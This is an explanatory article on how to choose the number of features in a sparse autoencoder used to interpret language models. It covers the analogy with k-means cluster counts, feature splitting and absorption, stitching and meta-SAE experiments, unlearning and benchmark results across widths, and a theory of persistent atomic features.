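# Choosing the size of a sparse autoencoder dictionary with cluster-number statistics

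## Why must someone choose how many features a dictionary has?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to describe the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long learned list. The list is the SAE's dictionary, each entry is a feature, and the number of entries is the dictionary's width. Training determines the features, but the width fixes the shape of the SAE's weight matrices, so a researcher has to choose it before training starts.

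Researchers work with dictionaries that range from under a thousand features to tens of millions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4, and cites another with 34 million, of which only 12 million were still active after training. Statisticians face a similar decision when they choose how many groups to sort data into, and they have developed many methods for making it. How useful those methods are for dictionaries depends on how closely a feature resembles a cluster and on what one wants from the features.

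### Activations and single neurons

For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), every layer of a language model computes a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, called activations. Each position in the vector is, loosely, a neuron. Researchers can record every neuron on any input, so an obvious way to study a model is to take one neuron, collect the texts that activate it, and look for what they share.

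Individual neurons often don't have a single meaning. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Some neurons have a single meaning, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, suggests that these may represent the network's most frequent or important features, while the other features share neurons.

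The usual explanation for the sharing is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features share one neuron. The first pushes it to +1, the second to −1, and each is present with a small probability p. Reading positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second goes wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². If features are rare, sharing therefore causes few errors. If networks do store features this way, a useful list of directions has to have more entries than the activation vector, but how many more is unknown.

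### How an SAE works

Call the activation vector x, its length n, and the width of the dictionary m. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one score per feature and then applies a rule σ that sets most of the scores to zero:

z = σ(Ex + b)

Here E is an m-by-n matrix of learned weights and b a list of m learned offsets. The numbers in z say how strongly each feature is active. The second half, the decoder, adds up the active features to rebuild the input:

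x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1, and c is a constant offset.

Two versions of σ matter for what follows. The older one, ReLU, replaces negative scores by zero. That alone does not leave many zeros, so training also adds a charge for the total amount of activation, known as an L1 penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and λ controls how strongly the loss penalizes feature activity. The alternative to ReLU is TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, so its basic loss is just the squared error. The average number of features active on one input is called L0. A researcher can set L0 directly with TopK, but has to adjust λ by trial and error to get the desired L0 with ReLU.

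Suppose the activation vector has two entries, x = (3, −1), and the dictionary has four directions: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The encoder scores x against each direction, with no offsets, and gets 3, −3, −1 and 1. ReLU keeps "right" at 3 and "down" at 1, so the decoder returns 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, −1) = (3, −1). This reconstructs x exactly with two active features. TopK with k = 1 keeps only "right" and returns (3, 0), for a squared error of 1.

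The L1 penalty also makes training favour activations that are too small. With the same numbers and λ = 1, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 4, all of it from the penalty. If both activations drop by 0.5, to 2.5 and 0.5, the squared error rises to 0.5 but the penalty falls to 3, for a total loss of 3.5. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason for preferring TopK.

### Clusters as a very restricted dictionary

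The most widely taught clustering method is k-means. It divides a set of points into K groups, each with a centre. Starting from K guessed centres, the algorithm assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The quantity it tries to make small is

SSE = Σₓ min_c ‖x − c‖²

that is, the squared distance from each point to its nearest centre, summed over all points. The user supplies K, and the algorithm returns K groups whether or not the data contain any.

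*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE's loss is exactly the k-means objective when the encoder activates a single feature for each input, always with the value 1, the decoder's columns are the cluster centres, and there is no sparsity penalty. A clustering is therefore a dictionary in which each input uses one entry at a fixed strength, and K, the number of clusters, is the width of that dictionary.

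Real SAEs relax both restrictions. The point (6, −2) is twice the point in the earlier example, and the four-direction dictionary represents it perfectly by activating the same two features at 6 and 2. A cluster centred on (3, −1) is a squared distance of 10 away, and k-means would need another centre to do better. SAEs can also combine features. K centres divide the space into K regions, but an SAE with m features of which k are active can produce as many regions as there are ways to choose k things from m. That is six regions for four features taken two at a time, and more than 10¹⁸⁰ for 16,384 features taken 64 at a time, a typical setting for a small model. Because these regions share directions, a feature doesn't have its own separate set of inputs as a cluster does, and statistics that require one label per data point need reworking before they apply.

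Textbook clustering problems are also smaller. They involve a handful of groups, perhaps a few dozen, so an analyst can try every K in the range. Nobody trains an SAE at every width up to 100,000, so in practice researchers double the width a few times and compare the results.

### Why a better fit cannot settle the number

It would be natural to train several dictionaries and keep the one with the lowest error. The trouble is that the widest one nearly always wins. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with the same data and the same sparsity penalty:

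| Width | Mean squared error | Fall from previous width | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | – | 35.2 |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 0.50 | 39.5 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 0.33 | 42.4 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 0.26 | 43.8 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 0.17 | 43.9 |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 0.13 | 42.9 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 42.4 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 0.07 | 43.9 |

Some of the early improvement comes from using more features per input, since L0 also rises. But L0 is nearly the same at 6,144 and 98,304 features, yet the error falls by almost a third between them.

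Someone must choose the number of centres in k-means because adding more can keep reducing the error until it reaches zero. Schubert (2022) explains in a footnote to *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that adding a centre on a point that has some error always lowers the total, and that the error is zero when there are as many centres as points. Something similar holds for SAEs. A wide dictionary can contain a narrower one plus features that never fire, so the best achievable error cannot go up with width, although an actual training run may fall short of the best. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input would reconstruct everything perfectly and be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". For this reason, they regard comparing errors across widths as unfair.

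A common response is the elbow heuristic, in which the analyst plots error against K and picks the point where the curve bends from steep to shallow. This assumes that centres up to the true number each capture a real group, while any beyond it only split real groups. Schubert's plot for three well-separated groups has a clear bend at three, but the plots for a single round cloud of points and for uniformly scattered points look much the same. On a line of evenly spread points, K centres leave about 1/K² of the original squared error (two centres leave a quarter, three a ninth), so the curve bends sharply even though there are no groups to find. On a test set with 25 groups, eight published formulas for locating the elbow gave answers between 3 and 38, and none gave 25.

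The SAE errors above have the same problem. One simple rule rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and picks the point where the curve lies farthest from the straight line joining its ends. For the GPT-2 figures, the rule picks 12,288 features on an ordinary width axis and 6,144 on a logarithmic one, which researchers normally use for these plots. If the experiment had stopped at 12,288 features, the rule would have picked 3,072 on an ordinary axis.

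There may be no elbow. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs. At a fixed number of active features, it gives the error as a constant floor plus a term proportional to a power of the width. With 32 active features, the fitted exponent is about −0.16, so each doubling of the width removes about 11% of the error above the floor. This reduction is the same from one thousand features to two thousand as from one million to two million, so no width stands out on the curve.

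A wider dictionary can also fit better by learning the wrong features. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe a blue square using two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can give every combination its own feature and describe the same square using one. The larger dictionary is sparser and reconstructs just as well, but it has no separate features for the individual colours and shapes that the model represents.

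An SAE with the right width can still miss most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare, and trained four types of SAE with 3,200 entries and the correct L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so their fit did not reveal that the TopK SAE had recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%.

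### Four meanings of "reliable"

If fit is a poor guide, it would be better to choose the width that gives reliable features. But researchers use "reliable" and similar words for several properties, and features can have some of these without the others.

A feature is *reproducible across seeds* if it reappears after retraining with a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measure this with a reappearance probability. They train many SAEs that differ only in seed and count how often a new dictionary contains a direction whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a stricter test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They match the features of two SAEs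 one to one, and count a pair as shared only if the encoder weights and the decoder directions both give that match, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Cluster analysts have long used a related idea, stability, to choose the number of clusters, K.

Even at a fixed width, reproducibility and fit can change separately. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on varying amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But for one SAE type on Google's Gemma-2-2B model, only 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

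In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), a feature *persists across widths*, or dictionary sizes, if every larger SAE trained on the same data contains a match for it. Researchers call it feature splitting when several narrower features replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. The broad feature fails the persistence test at the width where it disappears, though it might still reappear under every seed at its original width.

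A feature can also be *important to the model's behaviour*. Gerasimov and colleagues test this by removing chosen features from the SAE's reconstruction, putting the result back into the model in place of the original activations, and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. Features that improve the fit may not be important, because squared error counts any direction along which activations vary a lot, whether or not later layers use it. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE with 593 features in the neighbourhood of one such direction. The model's output barely changed when experimenters replaced the values along that direction with values from other inputs at tokens after the first.

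In the most demanding sense, a feature is *true of the model* if it is one of the units the model itself uses. Shi and colleagues treat this as a claim of identification, meaning that the learned directions are the model's own, up to their order, sign and scale. Whether such units exist is in dispute. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE's features as a practical way of dividing activation space, and doubt that they are a list of what the model "truly" uses. Peng and colleagues build a theory on the assumption that the units do exist, and accept that their number is unknown and probably very large. The true features are known for artificial data but not for language models, so the case that a real model's feature is true has to rest on measurable evidence, such as agreement between seeds, persistence and effects on behaviour.

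## What changes in the findings when the dictionary is made wider?

Widening a dictionary usually changes some existing features as well as adding new ones. Some features reappear almost unchanged, some split into several narrower ones, and some of the new features combine old ones. Two people who study the same model at different widths can therefore report different concepts and get different results when they switch features off to test their effect on the model's behavior.

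### Splitting and absorption

The standard example of feature splitting comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which trained SAEs with 512 to more than 131,000 features on a one-layer language model. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three. Leask and colleagues describe one as active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text.

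Weekdays split in a similar way. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found one weekday feature in a 768-feature dictionary for GPT-2 small. A dictionary with 49,152 features had separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on, plus a few that covered several days. The original weekday feature's direction was close to the average of the single-day directions. Similarly, if k-means divides one group into several, the old centre is the average of the new ones, weighted by their sizes. A clean split like this does little harm, because a researcher can group the day features to recover the weekday feature. Whether the extra features are worthwhile depends partly on description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the data using the dictionary.

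Other splits are less tidy. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on a property that is easy to verify, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's full activations, and compared it with the best-matching SAE features. Most of their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, "starts with L" had split into one feature for lower-case l and another for upper-case L. This split is as harmless as the weekday split.

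The letter S was different. Another SAE of the same width had a feature that was active on most tokens starting with S, and anyone looking at its strongest examples would have labelled it "starts with S", but it was inactive on the token "short". A second feature, specific to the word "short", was active instead. Its direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as in the main S feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information.

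Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used this information. Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. They call it feature absorption when a specific feature takes over part of a broader one, which then fails to activate on cases where it should.

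Absorption happens because it makes the dictionary sparser at no cost in accuracy. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and "short" as a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. Its activation vector on "short" is s + t. A dictionary with entries s and t needs both of them at strength 1. A dictionary with entries s and s + t needs only the second. Let p be the share of inputs where both concepts are present and q the share with "starts with S" alone. The average L1 penalty from these two features, leaving out the factor λ, is

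without absorption: 2p + q

with full absorption: p + q

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, and the proof by Chanin and colleagues also covers everything in between. If the "short" entry is t + δs, with δ between 0 and 1, the penalty is (2 − δ)p + q, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The proof allows entries longer than 1, which many SAEs forbid. With a fixed length of 1, the combined entry has to activate at √2, or about 1.41, so the reduction in the penalty on each "short" token shrinks from 1 to 0.59. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption still lowers their error by freeing one of the k places for another feature.

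Feature absorption happens even when the dictionary is the right width. In a simulation with four true features and a four-entry SAE, Chanin and colleagues recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When they changed the data so that the second feature occurred only together with the first, the SAE absorbed the first into the second. A method that found the true number of features would not have prevented the absorption.

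Absorption seems to get worse in wider dictionaries. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, it was more common at 65,000 features than at 16,000, and at low L0. This is plausibly because a wider dictionary has room for more entries like "short", each of which can take over a piece of a broader feature. The measured rates are probably too low, because Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if the main feature was completely inactive and a single other feature clearly dominated.

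### New information and rearranged information

If all the extra features came from splitting, a wider dictionary would only describe the same information more finely. Leask and colleagues devised a method called stitching to test whether it also contains information that the narrower one lacks. Because an SAE adds up its active features, a researcher can insert a feature from the wider SAE into the narrower one and see whether the reconstruction error falls.

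They first divide the wider SAE's features into two groups by cosine similarity. They call a feature novel if its cosine with every feature in the narrower SAE is below 0.7. Otherwise they call it a reconstruction feature, because it mostly reconstructs what the narrower SAE already covers. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary for GPT-2 small has a feature for the word "with" that has a cosine of 0.99 with one in the 768-feature dictionary. It also has a feature for "make sure" whose closest match in the narrower dictionary, a feature for words like "suggest" and "note", has a cosine of only 0.35.

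Bussmann and Leask inserted all 1,536 features into the 768-feature SAE, one at a time:

| Type of feature | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

96% of the novel features carried information that the smaller SAE was missing. Most reconstruction features increased the error, because the stitched SAE included the same information twice. Adding all 657 novel features cut the error by almost 10%. Going from 768 to 1,536 features cuts it by 18%, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement. Retraining noise is unlikely to explain why 43% of the features had no match, since 94% had one when Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal width.

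The researchers swapped in the reconstruction features by linking every pair of features from the two SAEs with a cosine similarity above 0.7, then replacing each linked group in the narrower SAE with its counterparts from the wider one. They inserted the novel features before swapping the linked groups at each step, going from 768 features to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and finally 12,288. Each round of insertions lowered the error and raised L0, and the swaps then lowered L0.

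The swaps' effect on the error is less clear. According to the main text, they lower it on average, but according to an appendix they generally raise it, and Bussmann and Leask also found that most individual swaps raised it. These statements are compatible if a few large improvements outweigh many small losses. Either way, the main benefit of swapping is greater sparsity.

Bussmann and Leask call their 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and for two Gemma Scope SAEs the dividing line was closer to 0.4. The threshold can also misclassify combinations. An equal mix of two directions at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it barely counts as a reconstruction feature, while an equal mix of three has a cosine of 0.58 with each and would count as novel, although it contains nothing new. Such cases must be uncommon in the step from 768 to 1,536, because nearly all the novel features there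 lowered the error, but they could matter more in wider dictionaries.

Many features remain when the dictionary is made wider. In three dictionaries that Peng and colleagues examined, between 48% and 73% of the features had a match in every larger dictionary.

### Composite features

Some reconstruction features were similar to several features of the narrower SAE. Splitting can't explain these, since a split feature has a single parent. Leask and colleagues suspected they were composites, like the "blue square" entry in their imagined dictionary of colours and shapes.

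Such composites lower the sparsity penalty, as absorption does. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, describing a blue square with both gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single "blue square" entry of length 1 activates at √2, which reduces the L1 penalty to about 1.41, and L0 falls from two to one. Absorption depends on one concept appearing always or mostly together with another, as "short" always does with "starts with S", but a composite can form even if colour and shape are independent.

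Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 entries if each is represented separately, but 100 if every colour-shape pair has its own entry. A narrow dictionary doesn't have room for many of these combined entries. In a wide one, training will favour them whenever they reduce the loss more than the extra entries could elsewhere.

Leask and colleagues looked for composites in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE was trained to rebuild each direction from about four of its 2,304 entries. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into entries for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It split the feature for the Android operating system into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

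These decompositions explain 55% of the variance in the feature directions. To test whether they make sense, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the entries active on one feature and asked which of five feature descriptions fitted best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The entries also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each entry's direction with the nearest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE worked almost as well. Much of the wide dictionary seems to consist of combinations of features that a narrow one already has.

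The evidence does not show that "Einstein" is nothing more than its parts. Almost half of the variance is unexplained, and it may contain what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The multiple-choice test is also fairly easy, because the four wrong answers are random features that a general idea of the topic is often enough to rule out. Finally, a model might have a separate unit for Einstein whose direction is near "scientist" only because the two are related, and a meta-SAE would decompose that unit too.

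Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, because narrow dictionaries leave information out and wide ones contain composite features. They are unsure whether such a list exists.

### Removing knowledge from a model

In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested whether differences between dictionaries change the results of unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model. They taught four language models facts about fictional authors, then tried to make each model forget one author while keeping the others.

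They trained ReLU SAEs with 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K and 64K features (K means 1,024) for every layer of every model. They ranked the features by the difference between their average activation on text about the target author and on text about the authors to be retained. While running the model, they then weakened the top 50 to 500 features. The feature with the largest difference kept about 2% of its activation, and the last one selected kept all of it.

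Their main score, selectivity, is the increase in the model's loss on the target author divided by the increase on the retained text. A value of 1 means equal harm to both, and higher values mean better-targeted forgetting. The table gives the average selectivity over all layers and the rise in median perplexity on each set of text (higher perplexity means worse predictions). Selectivity is averaged over separate experiments, so it doesn't exactly equal the ratio of the two perplexity increases.

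| Model | Selectivity, 4K → 64K | Harm to target author, 4K → 64K | Harm to retained text, 4K → 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 → 2.03 | 94.3 → 18.3 | 42.1 → 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 → 3.48 | 17.5 → 3.4 | 7.0 → 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 → 5.52 | 20.6 → 108.7 | 12.7 → 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 → 6.06 | 8.2 → 132.7 | 3.0 → 23.8 |

Wider dictionaries made forgetting more selective in the two largest models and slightly less selective in the smallest. In GPT-2 Large, nearly all of the change came between 8K and 32K, from 1.10 at 8K to 4.32 at 16K and 5.18 at 32K. The result for GPT-2 Medium is uncertain because the margin at 64K is ±0.86 and the ratio of the two harms hardly changes.

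In Llama, the 64K dictionary was twice as selective as the 4K one but did eight times as much damage to the knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. In GPT-2 Small, the intervention became about five times weaker on the target author as the dictionary widened. A fairer comparison would adjust the intervention's strength at each width until the target author was equally forgotten, then compare the damage to everything else.

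Hatua and colleagues attribute the gains to feature separation. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active on both the target author's text and the retained text by the number active on either. Among the 2,048 features with the largest difference scores, overlap fell from 0.90 to 0.47 in GPT-2 Large as the dictionary grew from 4K to 64K, but rose from 0.89 to almost 1 in GPT-2 Small. Both changes fit the selectivity results. GPT-2 Medium fits less well, because its overlap fell from 0.97 to 0.46 without a clear gain in selectivity. In Llama, overlap and selectivity both rose between 4K and 16K.

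The researchers kept the SAE type, learning rate and number of training passes the same at every width of a given model. This makes the widths easier to compare, but a 64K dictionary has to learn sixteen times as many features as a 4K one from the same text, so the widest dictionaries may have been undertrained.

A bigger problem is that sparsity may have changed with width. Hatua and colleagues describe the sparsity settings as fixed in the main text, but according to their appendix, the penalty weight for the GPT-2 models was inversely proportional to width, so it was sixteen times smaller at 64K than at 4K. Only Llama had a constant weight, and even that doesn't guarantee a constant L0, as the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues showed. Hatua and colleagues report neither L0 nor reconstruction error by width. Their gains could therefore come from having more features in the dictionary,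 from using more of them on each input, or from both.

Better reconstruction could also have contributed. As the paper describes the procedure, the model runs on the edited reconstruction instead of its original activations, so the measured harm includes the SAE's ordinary reconstruction errors. Large errors would hurt performance on both kinds of text and push selectivity towards 1, GPT-2 Large's value at 4K. The SAEs also learned only from retained text and may reconstruct text about the target author less well, which would raise selectivity without any targeted forgetting. Running the model on the reconstruction without weakening any features would separate these effects from those of the intervention.

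### Benchmark scores

The broadest comparison of widths comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They also evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million features. Their main results are for Gemma-2-2B:

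| Evaluation | What a good score means | Effect of greater width |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text well when it runs on the reconstruction | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can describe a feature and then predict where it is active | Improves |
| Absorption | Broad features stay active on specific cases | Worsens |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing a few features rids a classifier of an unwanted concept | Worsens for most SAE types |
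| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing one concept's features leaves other concepts intact | Worsens in Gemma Scope |
| Sparse probing | One feature is enough to detect a labelled concept | Changes little |
| Unlearning | The model loses dangerous biology knowledge and keeps the rest | Depends strongly on the layer |

The test for spurious correlations shows how a wider dictionary can worsen results. The researchers train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then remove the 20 features most closely tied to gender and test how well the classifier identifies professions in a balanced set. If gender has split into many features, or more specific features have absorbed parts of it, some gender information remains after the 20 are removed.

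Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with 5 to 500 features removed, to check whether wider dictionaries did worse only because 20 features are a smaller share of them. Most SAE types still did worse at 65,000 features than at 16,000.

The exception is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries together, so that the first entries must reconstruct the input without the rest. This keeps broad features from splitting. Wider Matryoshka SAEs were better at removing spurious correlations, and their absorption was only slightly worse. Karvonen and colleagues credit the nested design, but ordinary ReLU SAEs also improved on the correlation test between 16,000 and 65,000 features, though from a much lower starting point, so nesting can't fully explain the improvement. Still, at least some of the harm from extra width depends on how the SAE is trained.

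The gain in interpretability is weaker evidence than it looks. Narrow features are probably easier to describe, and a feature for "short" may score better than a feature for "starts with S" that has unexplained gaps. In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing, scored only slightly lower on interpretability than SAEs trained on the trained model.

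The decline on the correlation test seems to conflict with the gains that Hatua and colleagues found in their larger models. The results may differ because some targets are broader than others. Facts about one fictional author are narrow, and a wide dictionary may have features specific to them, whereas gender is broad and more likely to have split across several features. The first letter of a word is also broad, and Chanin and colleagues changed the model's answer about it more successfully with 16,000 features than with 65,000. Testing broad and narrow targets on the same SAEs would show whether this explanation holds.

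Smaller comparisons also find both benefits and drawbacks. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) applies dictionaries to the weights that turn a language model's final activations into scores for the next token. With the larger of its sparsity budgets, doubling the width improved the reconstruction but increased the share of features that are rarely active. *Med-SegLens* (2026) applies dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation vector to networks that outline structures in medical images. The narrowest had broad features, while the widest had split features and many that never activated. The paper recommends a factor of 16, but it tested only three sizes, so the best factor could be almost anywhere between 8 and 32.

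Scores can also change while the dictionary stays the same. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) evaluates SAEs with 16,000 to 524,000 features whose encoder refines the activations over as many as 40 steps. Accuracy at detecting concepts from a few features peaked within the first few steps. Scores on a test of changing one fact about a city or person without disturbing others were generally higher with more steps. A comparison of widths therefore depends on the encoder as well as the dictionary.

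Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining their evaluations into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. Leask and colleagues found that the effect of width can differ even within a single type of test. They measured how accurately one GPT-2 feature could detect a concept in each of eight data sets, and accuracy varied with width differently in each one. They recommend training SAEs of several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task.

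## Do any features survive at every width?

Leask and colleagues concluded from their stitching and meta-SAE experiments that the choice of dictionary size is subjective. Peng and colleagues give the most developed reply. In their theory, a model has a fixed set of true features, which they call atomic, and dictionaries of every width draw on it. A narrow dictionary finds the most common of these features, and a wider one keeps those and adds rarer ones. If this is right, many features of a narrow dictionary should reappear in every wider one.

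### The assumption behind the theory

The theory starts from one postulate. Every vector the model produces is an exact sum of at most K directions from a list of M, each multiplied by a positive strength. M may be enormous, but K is small. The directions must also be distinct enough that two different combinations never give the same vector. Formally, if A is the matrix of directions, there is a constant γ above zero such that

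‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of strengths v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The number is 2K because the difference between two combinations of K features involves at most 2K of them.

From this, Peng and colleagues prove that the list is unique. Suppose the inputs cover every combination of K features, at freely varying strengths. Then any dictionary that describes all the vectors exactly must use at least K features on some inputs. If it has fewer than M entries, it must use at least 2K features on some inputs. If it has M entries and never uses more than K at once, it must be the true list, up to order. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) also proves a uniqueness result, under different conditions.

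The theorem does not cover the dictionary of coloured shapes that Leask and colleagues imagined, which describes a blue square with one entry instead of two, because each colour and shape in it has a single fixed strength and no object is both blue and red. If one object had "blue" at strength 1 and "square" at 3, and another had the reverse, no single "blue square" direction could reproduce both. Whether the theorem applies to a real model therefore depends on how freely strengths vary in it, which is an empirical question.

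### The recovery principle

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M, and they reconstruct their inputs only approximately. The theory's main result, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let p₁, p₂, … be the prevalences of the true features, meaning the share of inputs on which each is active, from the most common to the rarest. Let T(m) be the total prevalence of all features after the m-th. A dictionary of width m is certain to contain a close match for feature i if

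pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

The constant C depends on the data and on how close the match has to be, but not on m or M.

The proof begins with a dictionary that holds the m most common true features. This dictionary makes errors only on inputs that contain rarer features, so its average error is at most proportional to T(m). The theorem assumes that training comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, so the trained dictionary's average error is also at most proportional to T(m). If the frequency of feature i is much larger than T(m), the trained dictionary must reconstruct most inputs containing i well.

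Now suppose K = 2 and i sometimes occurs with feature j and sometimes with feature l. To reproduce every mixture of i and j, the dictionary needs two directions that span nearly the same plane as i and j. It needs another such pair for i and l. The two planes meet only along i, so the direction the pairs share must be close to i. This argument fails if i and j always occur together, so the theorem requires every feature to occur without each of the others some of the time.

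The number of features this guarantees depends on how quickly prevalence falls. Suppose the i-th feature has a prevalence proportional to 1/i². The total prevalence of the features after the m-th is then about 1/m on the same scale. If C were 1, the condition would be 1/i² ≥ 1/m, or i ≤ √m. A width of 100 would guarantee the 10 most common features, and a width of 400 would guarantee 20. A larger C lowers both numbers, but quadrupling the width still doubles the number guaranteed. If prevalence is proportional to 1/i^α with α above 1, the guaranteed number grows as m^(1−1/α).

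This is a weak guarantee. Even with C = 1, it covers only 64 features at a width of 4,096 and 362 at 131,072, a smaller share of the wider dictionary. Peng and colleagues found that TopK SAEs do far better than this on artificial data. In one simulation, each input contained exactly 8 of 4,096 known features, and the SAEs also had k = 8. Between 94% and 96% of the features in the narrower dictionaries had a counterpart with similar activations in every wider one.

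Other simulations are less encouraging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) trained an SAE with a single entry on data with two correlated true features, and it learned a mixture of the two. An SAE with two entries recovered both. This is consistent with the recovery principle, which applies only to features that are common compared with everything the dictionary leaves out.

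The type of SAE matters too. In a variant of the simulation described earlier, which Korznikov and colleagues call the constant setting, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all the true features while three other types recovered almost none.

Recovery was least successful in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), which trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on data with 256 true features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered all the true features. In the best setting, which had a dictionary of 512 entries, an average of 3.6% of the true features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.95. With 256 entries and the same penalty, the share was 0.1%. Plascencia doubled the training time in one setting, and it made almost no difference.

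These SAEs had between 75 and 123 active features on an average input, whereas the data had between 4 and 8. With that many active features in 64 dimensions, wrong directions can fit the data as well as right ones. The recovery principle covers only dictionaries with at most K active features per input, so it doesn't apply here. Plascencia's result is therefore compatible with the theorem, but it shows that ordinary training may not produce the kind of dictionary the theorem describes.

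### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole passage into one vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each model, doubling the width at each step from 512 to 131,072. They then matched the features in each dictionary one to one with those in every wider dictionary, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

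| Width | Wider dictionaries to match | Persistent features, Gemini | Persistent features, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
| 4,096 | 5 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 2 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

The number of persistent features grows with width, as the theory predicts, and much faster than the guarantee requires. The percentages are harder to compare across widths, because a feature at 32,768 has to find a match in only two wider dictionaries, while a feature at 512 has to find one in eight. Some failures to match have nothing to do with width, since 13% of the Gemini features at 4,096 had no match in a second run at the same width with a different seed.

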